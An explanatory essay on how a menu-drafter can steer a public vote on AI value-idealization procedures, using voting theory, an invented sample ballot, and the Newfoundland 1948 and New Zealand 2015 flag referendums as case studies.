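# Open nomination, rival drafts and citizen-written menus in a public vote on how AI should idealize human values

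## How a single drafter can steer a ratification vote

A value-idealization procedure is a specified method for working out what people would want if they knew more and reflected better, so that an AI can act on it. It is meant to address the risk that a very capable AI could do great damage by carrying out to the letter requests that people make in haste, from false beliefs, or from motives they would disown when calmer. There are many such procedures, and they may lead to different results. A public could choose between them in a ratification vote, which adopts one procedure from a menu of options printed on the ballot or rejects them all. No public has held such a vote. If one did, the person or body that wrote the menu, called the drafter, could change the result without changing anybody's mind.

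A drafter has agenda-setting power when they can change a vote's result, without changing voters' preferences, by choosing the options, the wording, the ballot rule or the fallback (what happens if voters adopt nothing on the menu). Governments and campaigners have tried four remedies in votes on other subjects: options that outsiders add by petition, rival drafts, menus written by randomly chosen citizens, and ballots that let voters mark several options, choose again in a runoff or reject the whole menu. None of those votes was about how to idealize human values, so applying their lessons to such a vote requires further argument.

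### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known procedure of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition. The AI theorist Yudkowsky introduced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond but guesses wrong and asks for the empty box. His decision is for the empty box, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for the other one, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who gives Fred the empty box follows his request without helping him.

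The full procedure goes much further. The AI would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition accounts for people's influence on one another as well as their private reflection. In one of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

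He offers three rough measures of how much to trust such a result. Spread is the degree to which the model cannot predict which of several things Fred would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if he didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education before the result seemed obvious, and at a long distance he could not understand it.

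The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. It would also weigh wishes by how strong and settled they are, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled wish of 60%. In a passage he left in the final text, Yudkowsky doubted whether these rules belong in the starting procedure at all.

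Anyone building a procedure to idealize human values would have to decide how long the modelled people reflect, whether they reflect alone or together, whose minds to include, and how to weigh the strength of people's wishes against the number who hold them. Each set of answers gives a different procedure. Yudkowsky considered a version that would give effect to each individual's extrapolated wishes separately. He rejected it as a starting point because it would permanently fix the rules on how individuals may affect one another, whereas a collective procedure could still turn itself into an individual one. He also wanted the starting procedure to be able to rewrite itself, beginning with the question of which procedure people would want. But he allowed that different starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each best by its own standard, or that they might all converge.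 If they converge, it hardly matters which procedure the public ratifies, but if they don't, the starting point may decide the outcome, and no procedure on the list can make the choice impartially.

### The case for a vote, and Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky holds that the programmers of such a system are ordinary people who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He concedes that they still choose the starting point, and that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". A ratification vote would let the public make that decision, or at least veto it.

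He thinks direct voting is a bad idea as long as people's decisions fail to match their volitions. This objection applies to a ratification vote, because the voters are all in the position of Fred before anyone has told him about the diamond. He is also wary of letting people look at the predicted outcome and stop it. He considers a "Last Judge" who would look and answer yes or no, and then asks how Americans of 1800 would have judged the America of 2000. Many would have recoiled from things their descendants value.

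A drafter probably has more room to steer this vote than a vote on a school budget, because voters must choose among technical methods from short descriptions and cannot inspect the results. A defender of the vote can reply that voters would be judging a procedure, not its outcome, and that something outside the procedures has to select the first one. That reply seems sound, but it does not address the drafter's influence.

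### The setter model

The theory of the lone drafter comes from work on school budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed local votes in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a spending level and voters either approve it or get the fallback. They call this official the agenda setter. The reasoning applies to any set of options that can be arranged along a line.

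Idealization procedures can be placed on a scale from 0 to 100 by how far they let the AI depart from people's present views. At 0 the AI acts on those views as they stand, and at 100 it may depart from them without limit. This scale is close to Yudkowsky's notion of distance. Suppose the median voter's favourite position is 50, so half the electorate wants less departure and half wants more. The fallback is at 20, perhaps a rule that lets the AI correct only plain factual errors. The drafter would like 90. Each voter prefers whichever of two positions is closer to their own favourite.

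If the drafter proposes 90 and the fallback is 20, the halfway point between them is 55. Voters whose favourite is above 55 vote yes and those below it vote no, including the median voter at 50, so the proposal fails. A proposal at 78 moves the halfway point to 49, so the median voter and everyone above vote yes, and it passes. The limit is 80, where the median voter is equally far from the proposal and the fallback. More generally, with the median at *m* and the fallback at *f* below it, any proposal above *f* and below 2*m* − *f* wins a majority, and the drafter picks whichever it likes best.

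A position of 50 would beat either 20 or 78 in a two-way vote, but the drafter does not offer it and the voters cannot ask for it.

| Fallback | Proposals that pass | Drafter's best result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | between 40 and 60 | keeps the fallback, 60 |
| 45 | between 45 and 55 | just under 55 |
| 35 | between 35 and 65 | just under 65 |
| 20 | between 20 and 80 | just under 80 |
| 10 | between 10 and 90 | just under 90 |
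| 5 | between 5 and 95 | 90, its own favourite |

The further the fallback is below what the median voter wants, the further up the line the drafter can go. If the fallback is at or above the median, the drafter gains nothing from its position, because every proposal it would prefer to the fallback loses. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that offers to replace a bridge on the condition that the old one is demolished. The more decrepit the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve. When the old bridge is bad enough, all the voters in their example would rather have a cheaper replacement than the one they vote for. The example also shows that the median voter is not always decisive. When moving up the line bothers voters more or less than moving down it, the decisive voter can change with the fallback.

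Two of Romer and Rosenthal's applications bear on how an organizer might set up a ratification vote. In Oregon, school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a statutory amount, which the state calculated by increasing the district's 1916 base by 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a small base, many of which faced a fallback of zero, would spend more than otherwise similar districts with a large one, though they were still building the statistical test when they wrote. They also warned about "zero-base" budgeting, the proposal to let public programmes lapse unless legislators renewed them. Its supporters meant it as a check on agencies, but for programmes that a majority would not be willing to lose, it could strengthen whoever wrote the renewal. An organizer who declared that the AI's developer would decide everything alone if the vote failed might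 see this as an incentive to take the vote seriously, but it would also let the drafter get most positions on the line approved.

The model makes strong assumptions: the setter knows what every voter wants, everyone turns out, voters do not bargain with one another, and there is a single vote. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) extends the model to uncertain turnout and to a setter who exploits a sequence of elections. Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the law fixes the fallback and the setter cannot change it, which is too favourable to voters when applied to a ratification vote on AI. No law specifies what an AI should do if no idealization procedure is adopted, so the drafter, or whoever appoints the drafter, may well choose the fallback too. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between setters would bring the result back to the median, which is the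 hope behind rival drafts.

### A drafter who can propose again

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that voters can be badly mistaken if they reject the first proposal in the hope that the next will be better. In its model, the setter makes a proposal in each of a fixed, known number of rounds. Voters choose between the proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. The winner of the last round takes effect. Everyone knows everyone's preferences, voters look ahead, and the setter cannot commit in advance to future proposals.

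Given enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy from any initial fallback if, and only if, the problem is what they call manipulable: for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. One of their examples has four policies, which the setter ranks *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*. Three voters rank them as follows:

- *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*
- *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*
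- *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

All three voters prefer the fallback, *z*, to *w*, yet *w* wins when there are three rounds. The setter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and the voters know in advance that *w* will beat *x* by two votes to one in the last round. Rejecting *y* at the start would lead from *z* to *x* over the two remaining rounds, while accepting it leads to *w*. Two of the three voters prefer *w* to *x*, so *y* passes. Short-sighted voters would have followed the same path, so foresight does not protect them here.

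The condition fails when policies lie on a single line. Every position between the median voter and the setter's favourite is stable, because a majority would reject any move towards the setter's favourite and she would not propose a move away from it. The drafter at 90 who got just under 80 on the first attempt therefore gains nothing from a second. With two dimensions, the condition still fails if the setter's favourite lies outside the area that the voters' favourites span. With three or more dimensions, it holds for almost every arrangement of favourites, provided people prefer policies closer to their own favourite. It also holds for any problem if the setter can add transfers of money.

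Idealization procedures plausibly vary in at least three ways (whose wishes count, how much reflection the AI simulates, and how it combines the results), and a fourth would be when the public may reopen the question. A drafter with several rounds could therefore be much stronger than the 0-to-100 line suggests. Ali and colleagues point out that such an agenda setter gains from tying a simple question to other issues, even settled ones, and from a fixed deadline. The setter is much weaker in earlier models they cite, where bargaining can go on without end. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an earlier article in the *American Political Science Review*, traced the view that strategic voters limit an agenda setter's power to an assumption about the form agendas take, and found that the setter has more influence under the wider range of forms that parliaments allow.

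The assumption least likely to hold for a mass public is that the drafter knows what voters want. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) studies a drafter who lacks this knowledge but can revise a rejected proposal until something passes. In the simplest version, one voter is decisive. If positions are numbered upwards from the fallback, suppose this voter will accept anything up to 30 if cautious and up to 80 if bold. A drafter with a single proposal must either ask for a safe 30 or gamble on 80. When delay does little harm, a drafter who can revise gets 30 from the cautious voter and about 50 from the bold one in the equilibria that Evdokimov examines. The bold voter's favourite is 40, and she knows that 30 will be proposed next if she refuses, so she accepts nothing above 50, which is as far from 40 as 30 is.

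If there is a 30% chance that the voter is bold, the power to revise helps the drafter, whose average payoff is 36 with it and 30 without it. If the chance is 80%, the power hurts the drafter, who averages 46 with revisions and 64 with a single gamble. With several voters, the results depend on how well informed each voter is, and a higher approval threshold can help the drafter. So letting a drafter return after a defeat is not clearly dangerous or clearly safe for voters, at least while the drafter is unsure how they will respond.

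### The sample ballot

The setter model concerns one proposal against one fallback. Most of the drafter's choices are easier to see on a menu with several options, and the following ballot and electorate are invented for that purpose. Four procedures are in circulation:

- A: the AI acts on what better-informed versions of everyone would agree on.
- B: the AI follows the conclusions of a long simulated deliberation by a representative panel.
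- C: the AI aggregates people's informed preferences, without further reflection.
- D: the AI does no idealization for now, and the public reopens the question in 20 years.

A single drafter writes the menu for 100 voters. The drafter wants A, the closest of the four options to coherent extrapolated volition, and lists A, B and C, leaving out the fourth.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
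|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | A | D | B | C |
| 24 | B | D | C | A |
| 18 | C | D | B | A |
| 11 | D | B | C | A |
| 11 | D | C | B | A |

Each voter marks one option, and the option with the most marks wins. The 22 voters who would have chosen D split evenly between B and C, so the count is 36 for A, 35 for B and 29 for C. A wins, although 64 of the 100 voters rank it last.

D would have beaten every rival in a two-way vote, A by 64 to 36, B by 76 to 24, and C by 82 to 18, which makes it the majority-preferred option, or Condorcet winner. B would come next, since it beats A by 64 to 36 and C by 71 to 29. The setter model places options on a single line, but these voters' rankings do not fit on one. On a line, any voter's last choice must be at one end, so A and C, which some voters rank last, would have to be the two ends. The 36 voters who rank A first prefer D to B, so D would have to be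 next to A. But the 18 who rank C first also prefer D to B, so D would have to be next to C as well, which is impossible with B also between the ends.

The rankings cover only the four procedures, not how voters compare each one with the fallback. D is not the fallback, because it commits the AI to waiting and the public to a date.

### The drafter's levers

The most obvious way to steer the vote is through the text of each option. The drafter decides whether "everyone" in A includes children or people not yet born, and what the AI does when the better-informed versions of people disagree. Choosing this text corresponds to choosing 78 over 60 in the setter model. A drafter who wants A to win can also write B and C carelessly, leaving in each a defect that a competent supporter would have removed.

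The drafter can also steer the vote through the titles and summaries, which most voters will read instead of the text. A summary could describe A as "what we would all agree on if we knew the facts" or as "what a computer predicts we would say". A leads by only one mark, so if a less flattering summary moved a single voter from A to B, B would win by 36 to 35.

Romer and Rosenthal showed that a drafter can use the fallback as a threat, and the drafter can also exploit it by choosing when to hold the vote. Just after an alarming incident, doing nothing looks worst, so the fallback seems especially bad to voters. An early vote may come before anyone has worked out a competing procedure in enough detail to print. A firm closing date helps a drafter who has several rounds in which to make proposals.

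The drafter's victory depends on a ballot that lets each voter mark only one text. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compares two other rules, which legislatures use to choose among several texts. Under the amendment procedure, used in the US Congress and the British parliament, members vote on two texts at a time, and the winner is put against the next text. Under the successive procedure, common in continental Europe, they take the texts one by one and adopt the first that a majority prefers to all those still to come. If voters vote sincerely on the printed menu, the amendment procedure selects B in every order. The successive procedure selects B in four of the six possible orders. It selects C in the two that begin with B, because only 35 voters prefer B to both of the others and it is eliminated at once. Neither rule selects A in any order.

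The order of voting alone seems to have less influence than its reputation suggests. Bredereck and colleagues found that, in real-world voting data, a chair could very rarely have changed the winner just by rearranging the order. They also note that a majority-preferred option wins under the amendment procedure from any position, but under the successive procedure it is certain to win only from one of the last two.

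If the ballot had listed only A and B, B would have won by 64 to 36, and C would have beaten A by the same margin in a vote between those two. The drafter needs both B and C on the ballot to split the voters who dislike A. An observer who took three options as more generous than two would therefore misjudge the drafter.

The drafter can still steer the vote by leaving an option off the ballot. D is easy to exclude, because the drafter can respectably argue that a ballot on idealization procedures should list only procedures, and D just postpones the question. The count would not reveal the omission, since it records only marks for printed options and shows a close contest that A won by one vote. The finding about amendment votes does not solve this problem, because it applies to a majority-preferred option only if that option is on the agenda. Someone would have to add D to the ballot before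 it could win, and whether it then won would depend on the ballot rule.

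## Newfoundland 1948: an option added against the drafters' advice

In 1948 the voters of Newfoundland chose an option that the drafters of their menu had voted to leave off the ballot. Newfoundland is now part of Canada, but at the time it was a separate British dominion. It had given up self-government in 1934 after a financial collapse, and Britain had since run it through a Commission of Government made up of a governor and six commissioners. The Second World War brought prosperity, and in December 1945 the British government announced that Newfoundlanders would elect a National Convention to study the country's finances and recommend forms of government for a referendum.

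The Convention's 45 members began work in September 1946 and could only advise. *Negotiating Final Terms of Union with Canada*, by the historians Baker and Neary, reports that the British government kept the final decision on the ballot. The Convention was therefore the drafter, and the British government was the admission authority, the body that decides whether a proposed option may appear on the ballot.

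### The drafters and their favourite

All the members accepted two of the options, which were responsible government (a return to the self-government of before 1934) and keeping the Commission. They quarrelled over confederation, which meant joining Canada as a province. Its leading advocate was Joseph Smallwood, a broadcaster who sat in the Convention. In the summer of 1947 he went to Ottawa with a delegation led by F. Gordon Bradley, then the Convention's chairman. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The Newfoundland National Convention, 1946-1948* describes how the two men prolonged the visit in the hope of getting draft terms of union. Drafters can also influence a vote through its timing, and these two, who were in the minority, expected the delay to push the referendum from the autumn into 1948 and give them longer to campaign.

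On 28 January 1948, after an all-night debate, the Convention voted 29 to 16 against Smallwood's motion to add confederation to the ballot. The report that the Newfoundland National Convention (1948) sent to London also lists members' preferred forms of government. Twenty-eight chose responsible government, 12 chose confederation over it, and nobody chose the Commission. All 28 had voted against Smallwood's motion. The majority thus proposed a referendum between responsible government and the Commission, even though no member had chosen the Commission.

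Many of the drafters had a respectable reason for leaving out union with Canada. They held that only an elected Newfoundland government could properly negotiate it, so responsible government had to come first. The drafter of the sample ballot could give a similar reason for leaving off D.

William Keough was one of four members of the Newfoundland National Convention (1948) who voted to include confederation without stating a preference. He told the Convention that its task was to recommend possible forms of government, and that announcing a favourite would influence the referendum. He thought that if even one person on the island wanted to vote for confederation, that person was entitled to the chance. Taken literally, this would put almost anything on a ballot, but Keough also considered whether anything in Canada's terms made them unfit to put to the people, and found nothing.

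### The petition and the announcement

The Convention dissolved on 30 January, and the next evening Bradley went on the radio. He called the majority "29 dictators" and asked listeners to demand confederation by telegram. FitzGerald (1992), in *The Confederation of Newfoundland with Canada, 1946-1949*, notes that Bradley told them to wire him in St. John's instead of cabling London. Wiring him was cheaper for listeners and gave the confederates the names of their supporters in every settlement. By 3 February, 500 telegrams bearing 11,000 names had arrived.

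Accounts differ on the final number. FitzGerald gives 49,769, which comes from Harold Horwood, a confederate who helped with the count. Anderson's popular account, *March 31, 1949*, gives about 60,000. The lower figure is better supported, because Smallwood claimed about 50,000 in the letter he sent with the telegrams on 14 February. Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, puts the July electoral register at 176,297 names, so the petition amounted to about 28% of the electorate, or 34% by Anderson's figure.

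Even 28% is probably too high. Wick Collins of the Responsible Government League, which campaigned against confederation, said that nobody had ever scrutinised the petition and that many of the people named on it were not qualified to sign. Collins was partisan, but FitzGerald also doubts that 50,000 people signed. Illiteracy was common in the fishing villages, heads of households were used to speaking for their families, and he suspects that some names came from tombstones.

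On 11 March the British government announced that confederation would be on the ballot. Philip Noel-Baker, the minister responsible for Commonwealth relations, wrote the despatch, which appears in Hansard's *Newfoundland National Referendum*. If no option won an absolute majority, there would be a second referendum without the option that came last.

Noel-Baker also altered the options. He limited the Commission to five more years, a limit the Convention had not suggested. Smallwood's motion had specified confederation on the terms that Canada proposed in November 1947, but Noel-Baker worded the petitioners' option on the ballot only as "Confederation with Canada". FitzGerald reports that Bradley was privately disheartened by this wording because voters might not know whether they were accepting Canada's terms or only the principle of union.

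### The two votes

Baker and Neary give the results as follows.

| Option | 3 June 1948 | 22 July 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible government | 69,400 (44.55%) | 71,334 (47.66%) |
| Confederation | 64,066 (41.13%) | 78,323 (52.34%) |
| Commission of Government | 22,311 (14.32%) | not on the ballot |

Turnout was about 88% in June and 84% in July, according to *Newfoundland's 1948 Referendum* (Blake, 2018). Responsible government led by 5,334 votes in June, so Newfoundland would have returned to it if a plurality had been enough to win. About 6,000 fewer people voted in July, but confederation gained 14,257 votes and responsible government gained 1,934. Confederation therefore needed both a place on the ballot and a runoff to win.

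The July result reflects seven more weeks of campaigning as well as the preferences of June. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums* recounts that the confederates appealed to Protestant voters in those weeks by stressing the Catholic Church's part in the first vote. Confederation also never faced the Commission alone, so it is not certain that a majority preferred it to each alternative. Still, almost two-thirds of an elected drafting body had voted to withhold an option that a majority of voters chose six months later.

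### Did the petition change the decision?

FitzGerald reconstructs the decision from British and Canadian government files. The governor of Newfoundland, Gordon Macdonald, arrived in London on 10 January, before the Convention had voted, and pressed ministers to include confederation. By 3 February Lord Addison, Noel-Baker's predecessor, supported him, provided that Canada did not object. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, agreed but wanted to hear from Noel-Baker, who was in New York. Noel-Baker agreed on 12 February, and Smallwood delivered the petition two days later.

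In *Newfoundland's Union with Canada, 1949*, Neary (1983) traces the policy back to 1945. The British Treasury had refused to pay for the island's reconstruction, so officials looked for another backer and reached an understanding with Ottawa that confederation was Newfoundland's "natural destiny". They set up the Convention as an advisory body and kept control of the ballot. Neary concludes that the government needed no persuading and that Smallwood was "facilitating the inevitable".

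Some evidence suggests that the telegrams did convince the British. FitzGerald cites Gerard Chadwick, a participant observer who believed they had, and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, implied the same in his parliament on the day of the announcement. British ministers may also have heard about the campaign before they saw any names, since telegrams had been arriving for several days when Attlee gave his view, and the Canadian high commissioner was reporting the numbers to Ottawa.

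The petition probably did not cause the decision. Macdonald was arguing for confederation weeks before Bradley's broadcast, and the motive that Neary describes was years older. The usual alternative, that the petition served as cover, is less clear. Neary supposes that the British welcomed a pretext, but he also notes that they did not use the petition in their formal justification. In the despatch, Noel-Baker wrote that the issues were now clear enough for a vote and referred to the number of Convention members who had supported inclusion. He came closest to mentioning the petition a year later, when he told the House of Commons, in Hansard's *British North America Bill* (1949), that this minority had been "strongly supported outside".

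The petition may also have helped the government less directly. Macdonald had warned that if Noel-Baker visited Ottawa, opponents might think Britain was forcing confederation on Newfoundland. A visible campaign by Newfoundlanders made that harder to argue. The petition also helped the confederates after the announcement, because they recruited about 100 local organisers from the names they had collected.

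### The complaint that Britain had overruled the Convention

The opponents of confederation had expected the Convention's advice to determine the options on the ballot. According to Hansard's *Status of Newfoundland* (1949), Lord Sempill protested in the House of Lords that the authorities had "cast aside" a decision of the island's elected representatives. Lord Ammon replied for the government that the Convention's pro-confederation minority was large enough to justify adding its option.

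Noel-Baker told the Commons that excluding confederation would have disenfranchised a large number of voters, and that the referendum had shown them to be more than half. That is a fair point against the Convention, but it does not help an admission authority that has to decide before anybody votes. The Conservative MP Oliver Stanley thought the procedure possibly unwise but not unfair, and said that, as far as he could tell, nobody in Newfoundland had seriously complained about it before the first referendum. He was wrong about the menu. FitzGerald found that two Newfoundland newspapers attacked the addition of confederation within days of the announcement, and 32 lawyers had petitioned against it in February.

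Neary's defence of the British is more persuasive. They wanted confederation, but they were unsure that it would win and had plans ready to restore responsible government if it lost. Voters still had both of the Convention's options, although one now had a time limit. Adding an option takes less from voters than removing one, but it can still change the result, and the Convention's majority had good reason to feel that one agenda setter had replaced another.

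### Asking for a place and having a right to one

The confederates' petition was only a request. No law set how many signatures it needed, who would check them, or how the government had to respond. The government could have refused it however many people signed, and could have added confederation to the ballot without a petition.

In November 1948 the opponents sent a petition of their own. Hansard (1948), which prints the text, records some 50,000 signatures, almost the same number as Smallwood's. The petition called the referendum "a denial of the majority vote of the National Convention" and asked the House of Commons to restore responsible government. A clerk read it aloud, and it was left "to lie upon the Table". These petitioners wanted Parliament to set aside a completed vote, a much larger request than adding a line to a ballot paper, so the comparison is imperfect. But Smallwood's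 petition, the one that succeeded, also asked for what the British government already wanted.

A third group wanted union with the United States on the ballot. FitzGerald reports that it made its own radio appeal on 7 February and had collected about 2,000 telegrams. Its option never appeared, perhaps simply because the group had so few telegrams, but no number would have given it a right to a place.

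Under a binding right of nomination, a rule made in advance sets the number of valid signatures an option needs and the deadline for collecting them, as in Swiss cantonal law. The authority must print any option that qualifies, even if it opposes the option. Somebody has to check the signatures, and a list like Smallwood's, with whole families under one name, might well have failed. The right also has to protect the option's wording. Otherwise the authority can admit an option and then reword it, as Noel-Baker did.

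### A petition for D

Suppose the supporters of D, the option to wait and reopen the question in 20 years, petition for a place on the sample ballot. Only 22 of the 100 voters rank D first, so to match Newfoundland's 28% they would need at least six signatures from other voters. These should not be hard to find, since all the other voters rank D second.

Adding D to the ballot would not be enough to make it win. If each voter marks one option, A has 36 votes, B has 24, D has 22 and C has 18. A still wins, and its lead grows from one vote to 12. The British rule for Newfoundland dropped the last-placed option after the first vote. With three options, that leaves a runoff between the top two, but with four it leaves three options for the next vote.

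| Rule | Winner without D | Winner with D |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes wins | A | A |
| Runoff between the top two | B | B |
| Drop the last option and vote again until one has a majority | B | D |

Under the last rule, C drops out first and its 18 voters move to D. B drops out next, its 24 voters also move to D, and D beats A by 64 to 36. So the petitioners would have to care about the ballot rule as much as about the menu.

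They would also have to ask who the admission authority is. In a ratification vote it might be the company that develops the AI, a government or an international body, and each could have a favourite. A developer might prefer the procedure that is cheapest to build or that lets it release its system soonest. Whether D suited the developer would depend on what it could do with the AI during the 20 years. A government might prefer the procedure that gives most weight to its own citizens. The members of an international body would probably favour different options. If any member could block an option, D would have to be acceptable to all of them. If a majority decided, it would be in the same position as the 29 in the Convention.

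An authority with a favourite will probably grant petitions that help its favourite or do it no harm. If it wants A and the option with the most votes wins, it can admit D and look generous, because A wins anyway. If it wants B and options drop out one at a time, it has a reason to refuse D. It can even use a petition to steer the vote. If the menu contained only A and B, an authority that wants A could grant a petition for C, which would draw enough voters away from B to let A win, and observers would think the authority was listening to the public.

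Newfoundland's petitioners succeeded in a situation that may be uncommon. The body that drafted the options and the body that could add to them wanted different results, so the side that lost in the first could appeal to the second. If an AI developer both wrote the menu and ruled on additions, D's supporters would be appealing to the body that had left D out. Their petition might still embarrass the developer or bring supporters together, but a right of nomination would serve them much better.

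Such a right would still leave the authority some discretion, because somebody would have to decide whether a nominated procedure is defined well enough to build. That is harder to judge than whether Newfoundland could join Canada. If the developer made that judgement alone, it could cite technical grounds to reject an option it disliked, which the right would otherwise prevent. Supporters of A could also collect signatures for C to split the vote against A.

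## New Zealand 2015: open submissions and an official shortlist

In 2015 New Zealand's government was planning a national vote on whether to replace the flag, which has the British Union Jack in one corner, and it invited the public to design alternatives. Anyone could submit a design without collecting signatures, and people sent in more than 10,000. An appointed panel picked four for the ballot, and Parliament added a fifth, Red Peak, after a public protest. Nomination was unusually open, but this left most of the drafter's power intact and moved it to the filter, the step that cuts many proposals down to a shortlist.

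### From 10,292 designs to four

Voters would rank the alternative designs in one binding postal vote, then choose between the winner and the existing flag in a second. The Cabinet Office (2014) gave a cross-party group of MPs the job of nominating people for an independent Flag Consideration Panel, which would draw up the shortlist. John Burrows, an emeritus professor, chaired the 12-member panel, which included a writer, a former rugby player and a historian of the flag, but no designer.

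The panel decided against a design competition. Burrows (2015), in *Proposed public engagement process for the Flag Consideration Project*, told the responsible minister that designers might campaign for their own work, which would not suit such a serious decision. The panel also had to weigh matters that the public would probably overlook, and he wanted it to be able to choose "without having to justify why popular designs were not selected". Because it might merge two people's designs or have a professional improve an amateur's idea, the panel kept the power to draft options as well as select them.

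By the time submissions closed on 16 July, 10,292 designs had met the minimum standards. According to *Update on the process to select four alternative designs* (Burrows, 2015), every panel member looked at every one. The panel then published a longlist of 40, including Red Peak, an arrangement of triangles by Aaron Dustin. Two designers, Kyle Lockwood and Sven Baker, accounted for ten of the 40.

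Some exclusions had little to do with taste. The panel ruled out the Tino Rangatiratanga flag, a Māori flag, because of firm views it had heard at a meeting at Waitangi. NZHistory's *2016 flag referendum long list* records that one longlisted design was removed after a copyright claim. Any panel that filters submissions will have to make decisions of this kind, and they give it respectable grounds for removing entries.

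The shortlist of four flags took effect on 1 September. Two were the same Lockwood design in different colours, with a silver fern beside the stars of the Southern Cross. The third was a black and white fern, and the fourth was a koru, the spiral of an unfurling fern frond.

### The criteria and the complaint

The angriest criticism came from the economist Gareth Morgan, who argued in *Flag Consideration Panel Fails Miserably* that the prime minister, John Key, would have received the same list if he had simply asked for the four best silver ferns. Key had publicly endorsed Lockwood's design. Morgan had a stake in the outcome because he had sponsored his own design competition, and its winner, which resembled Red Peak, had reached the longlist but not the final four. But Cham (2026), in *Insiders look back on the failed attempt to change New Zealand's flag*, quotes Lockwood himself as still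 confused that the panel took two versions of his flag when it could have taken one.

The New Zealand Flag Consideration Panel's *Summary* (2015) lists four criteria for a flag. It had to be unmistakably from New Zealand, follow the principles of good flag design and age well, allow all New Zealanders to see themselves in it, and be free of legal or other obstacles to its use. These are sensible tests of a single flag, but none of them concerns the shortlist as a set, so four nearly identical flags could pass them all.

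The panel had considered this and defended its choice in a statement that appears in Scoop's *Images, Video*. It acknowledged that it could easily have picked one fern, one Southern Cross, one koru and one abstract or kiwi design, but it took its mandate to be choosing the strongest designs, whatever their category. This position is coherent, because a more varied list would have given voters a flag the panel thought mediocre in place of a better one.

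It is less convincing as an account of what a shortlist is for. If the panel's judgement of strength were enough, the panel could have named one flag and skipped the first vote. The public voted because people disagreed about which designs were strong, and the panel settled much of that disagreement beforehand by choosing the shortlist.

The charge that the panel served Key is harder to assess. The published papers contain no instruction from him, and a panel that listened to the public might well have chosen ferns without one. Le Bas, in *Flagpost*, describes an unofficial website where people could vote on the submissions and tag them with meanings. The fern was among the three most common symbols there, both in all the submissions and in those with the most votes. Le Bas offered his findings to help with the selection, but the panel did not respond. Burrows had told the minister that such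 websites were a risk, because people might expect the panel to choose the designs they had rated highly.

The panel reached a unanimous decision by discussion. Outside advisers on design, flags and Māori custom saw only a preliminary longlist. The panel did not take a vote, score or rank the designs, or record their merits or faults, so nobody can reconstruct why Red Peak lost to the koru. Malcolm Mulholland, the panel's flag historian, came closest to giving a reason when he said that most of the people they met had struggled with abstract designs. A panel that doesn't record its reasons cannot easily show that it was unbiased, even if it was.

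### How Red Peak got on the ballot

Within about a week of the announcement, more than 20,000 people had signed an online petition for Red Peak. Like the telegrams in Newfoundland, the petition had no legal force. SBS's *NZ PM rejects vocal campaign to have 'Red Peak' flag added* reports that Key refused, saying a fifth flag would require a law change and the government was not going back to Parliament to make it. A spokeswoman for the panel said it could not act either, because the matter was now outside its mandate.

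The petition grew to more than 50,000 signatures, equal to about 1.6% of enrolled voters. Key now said he would consider an addition if the other parties did not play games with it, and he accused Labour, the main opposition party, of doing so. SunLive's *Red Peak flag now an option* (2015) explains that Labour was considering using the change to alter the referendum process. The Greens broke the deadlock by offering a bill that only added Red Peak.

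*New Zealand Flag Referendums (First Flag Referendum) Amendment Order 2015* (Office of the Deputy Prime Minister, 2015) contains the official chronology. The Greens announced their bill on 22 September, and the attorney-general arranged drafting help the same day. On 23 September a small party, New Zealand First, blocked the Greens from introducing the bill, so the government introduced it instead. Parliament passed it on 24 September under urgency, a procedure for hurrying bills through, with only New Zealand First voting against. The new ballot took effect on 2 October, seven weeks before voting began.

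Once enough parties wanted to remove the legal obstacle that Key had described, they did so in two days. The petitioners had needed the prime minister to change his mind and a rival party to give him an acceptable way to do it. Designers of the other longlisted flags had no comparable route to the ballot.

### The two votes and the bill

Voters could rank as many of the five designs as they liked. If no design had a majority, the count dropped the last one and moved each of its ballots to the voter's next choice. The final report in the Electoral Commission's *First Referendum on the New Zealand Flag* (2015) gives these figures:

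| Design | First preferences | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockwood's fern, red, white and blue | 580,241 | 41.64% | 655,466 in the final count |
| Lockwood's fern, black, white and blue | 559,587 | 40.15% | won with 670,790 |
| Red Peak | 122,152 | 8.77% | out after the third count |
| Black and white fern | 78,925 | 5.66% | out after the second count |
| Koru | 52,710 | 3.78% | out after the first count |

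Turnout was 48.78%, and nearly 10% of the ballots did not show a clear first preference. Some of these may have been protests. In a 2011 referendum, New Zealanders were asked which voting system they would choose if the country changed its system, and a third of the ballots on that question were informal. People who do not want a change may leave such a question blank.

In the second vote, in March 2016, turnout rose to 67.78%. The existing flag won by 57% to 43%, the NZ Herald reported. The project cost an estimated NZ$21.8 million out of a budget of NZ$25.7 million, according to *Flag Consideration Project Budget Update (provisional)* (Webster, 2016). The Electoral Commission's share, mostly for running the votes, was NZ$13.5 million. Adding Red Peak cost about NZ$263,000, largely because the panel had to reprint brochures and redo its advertising.

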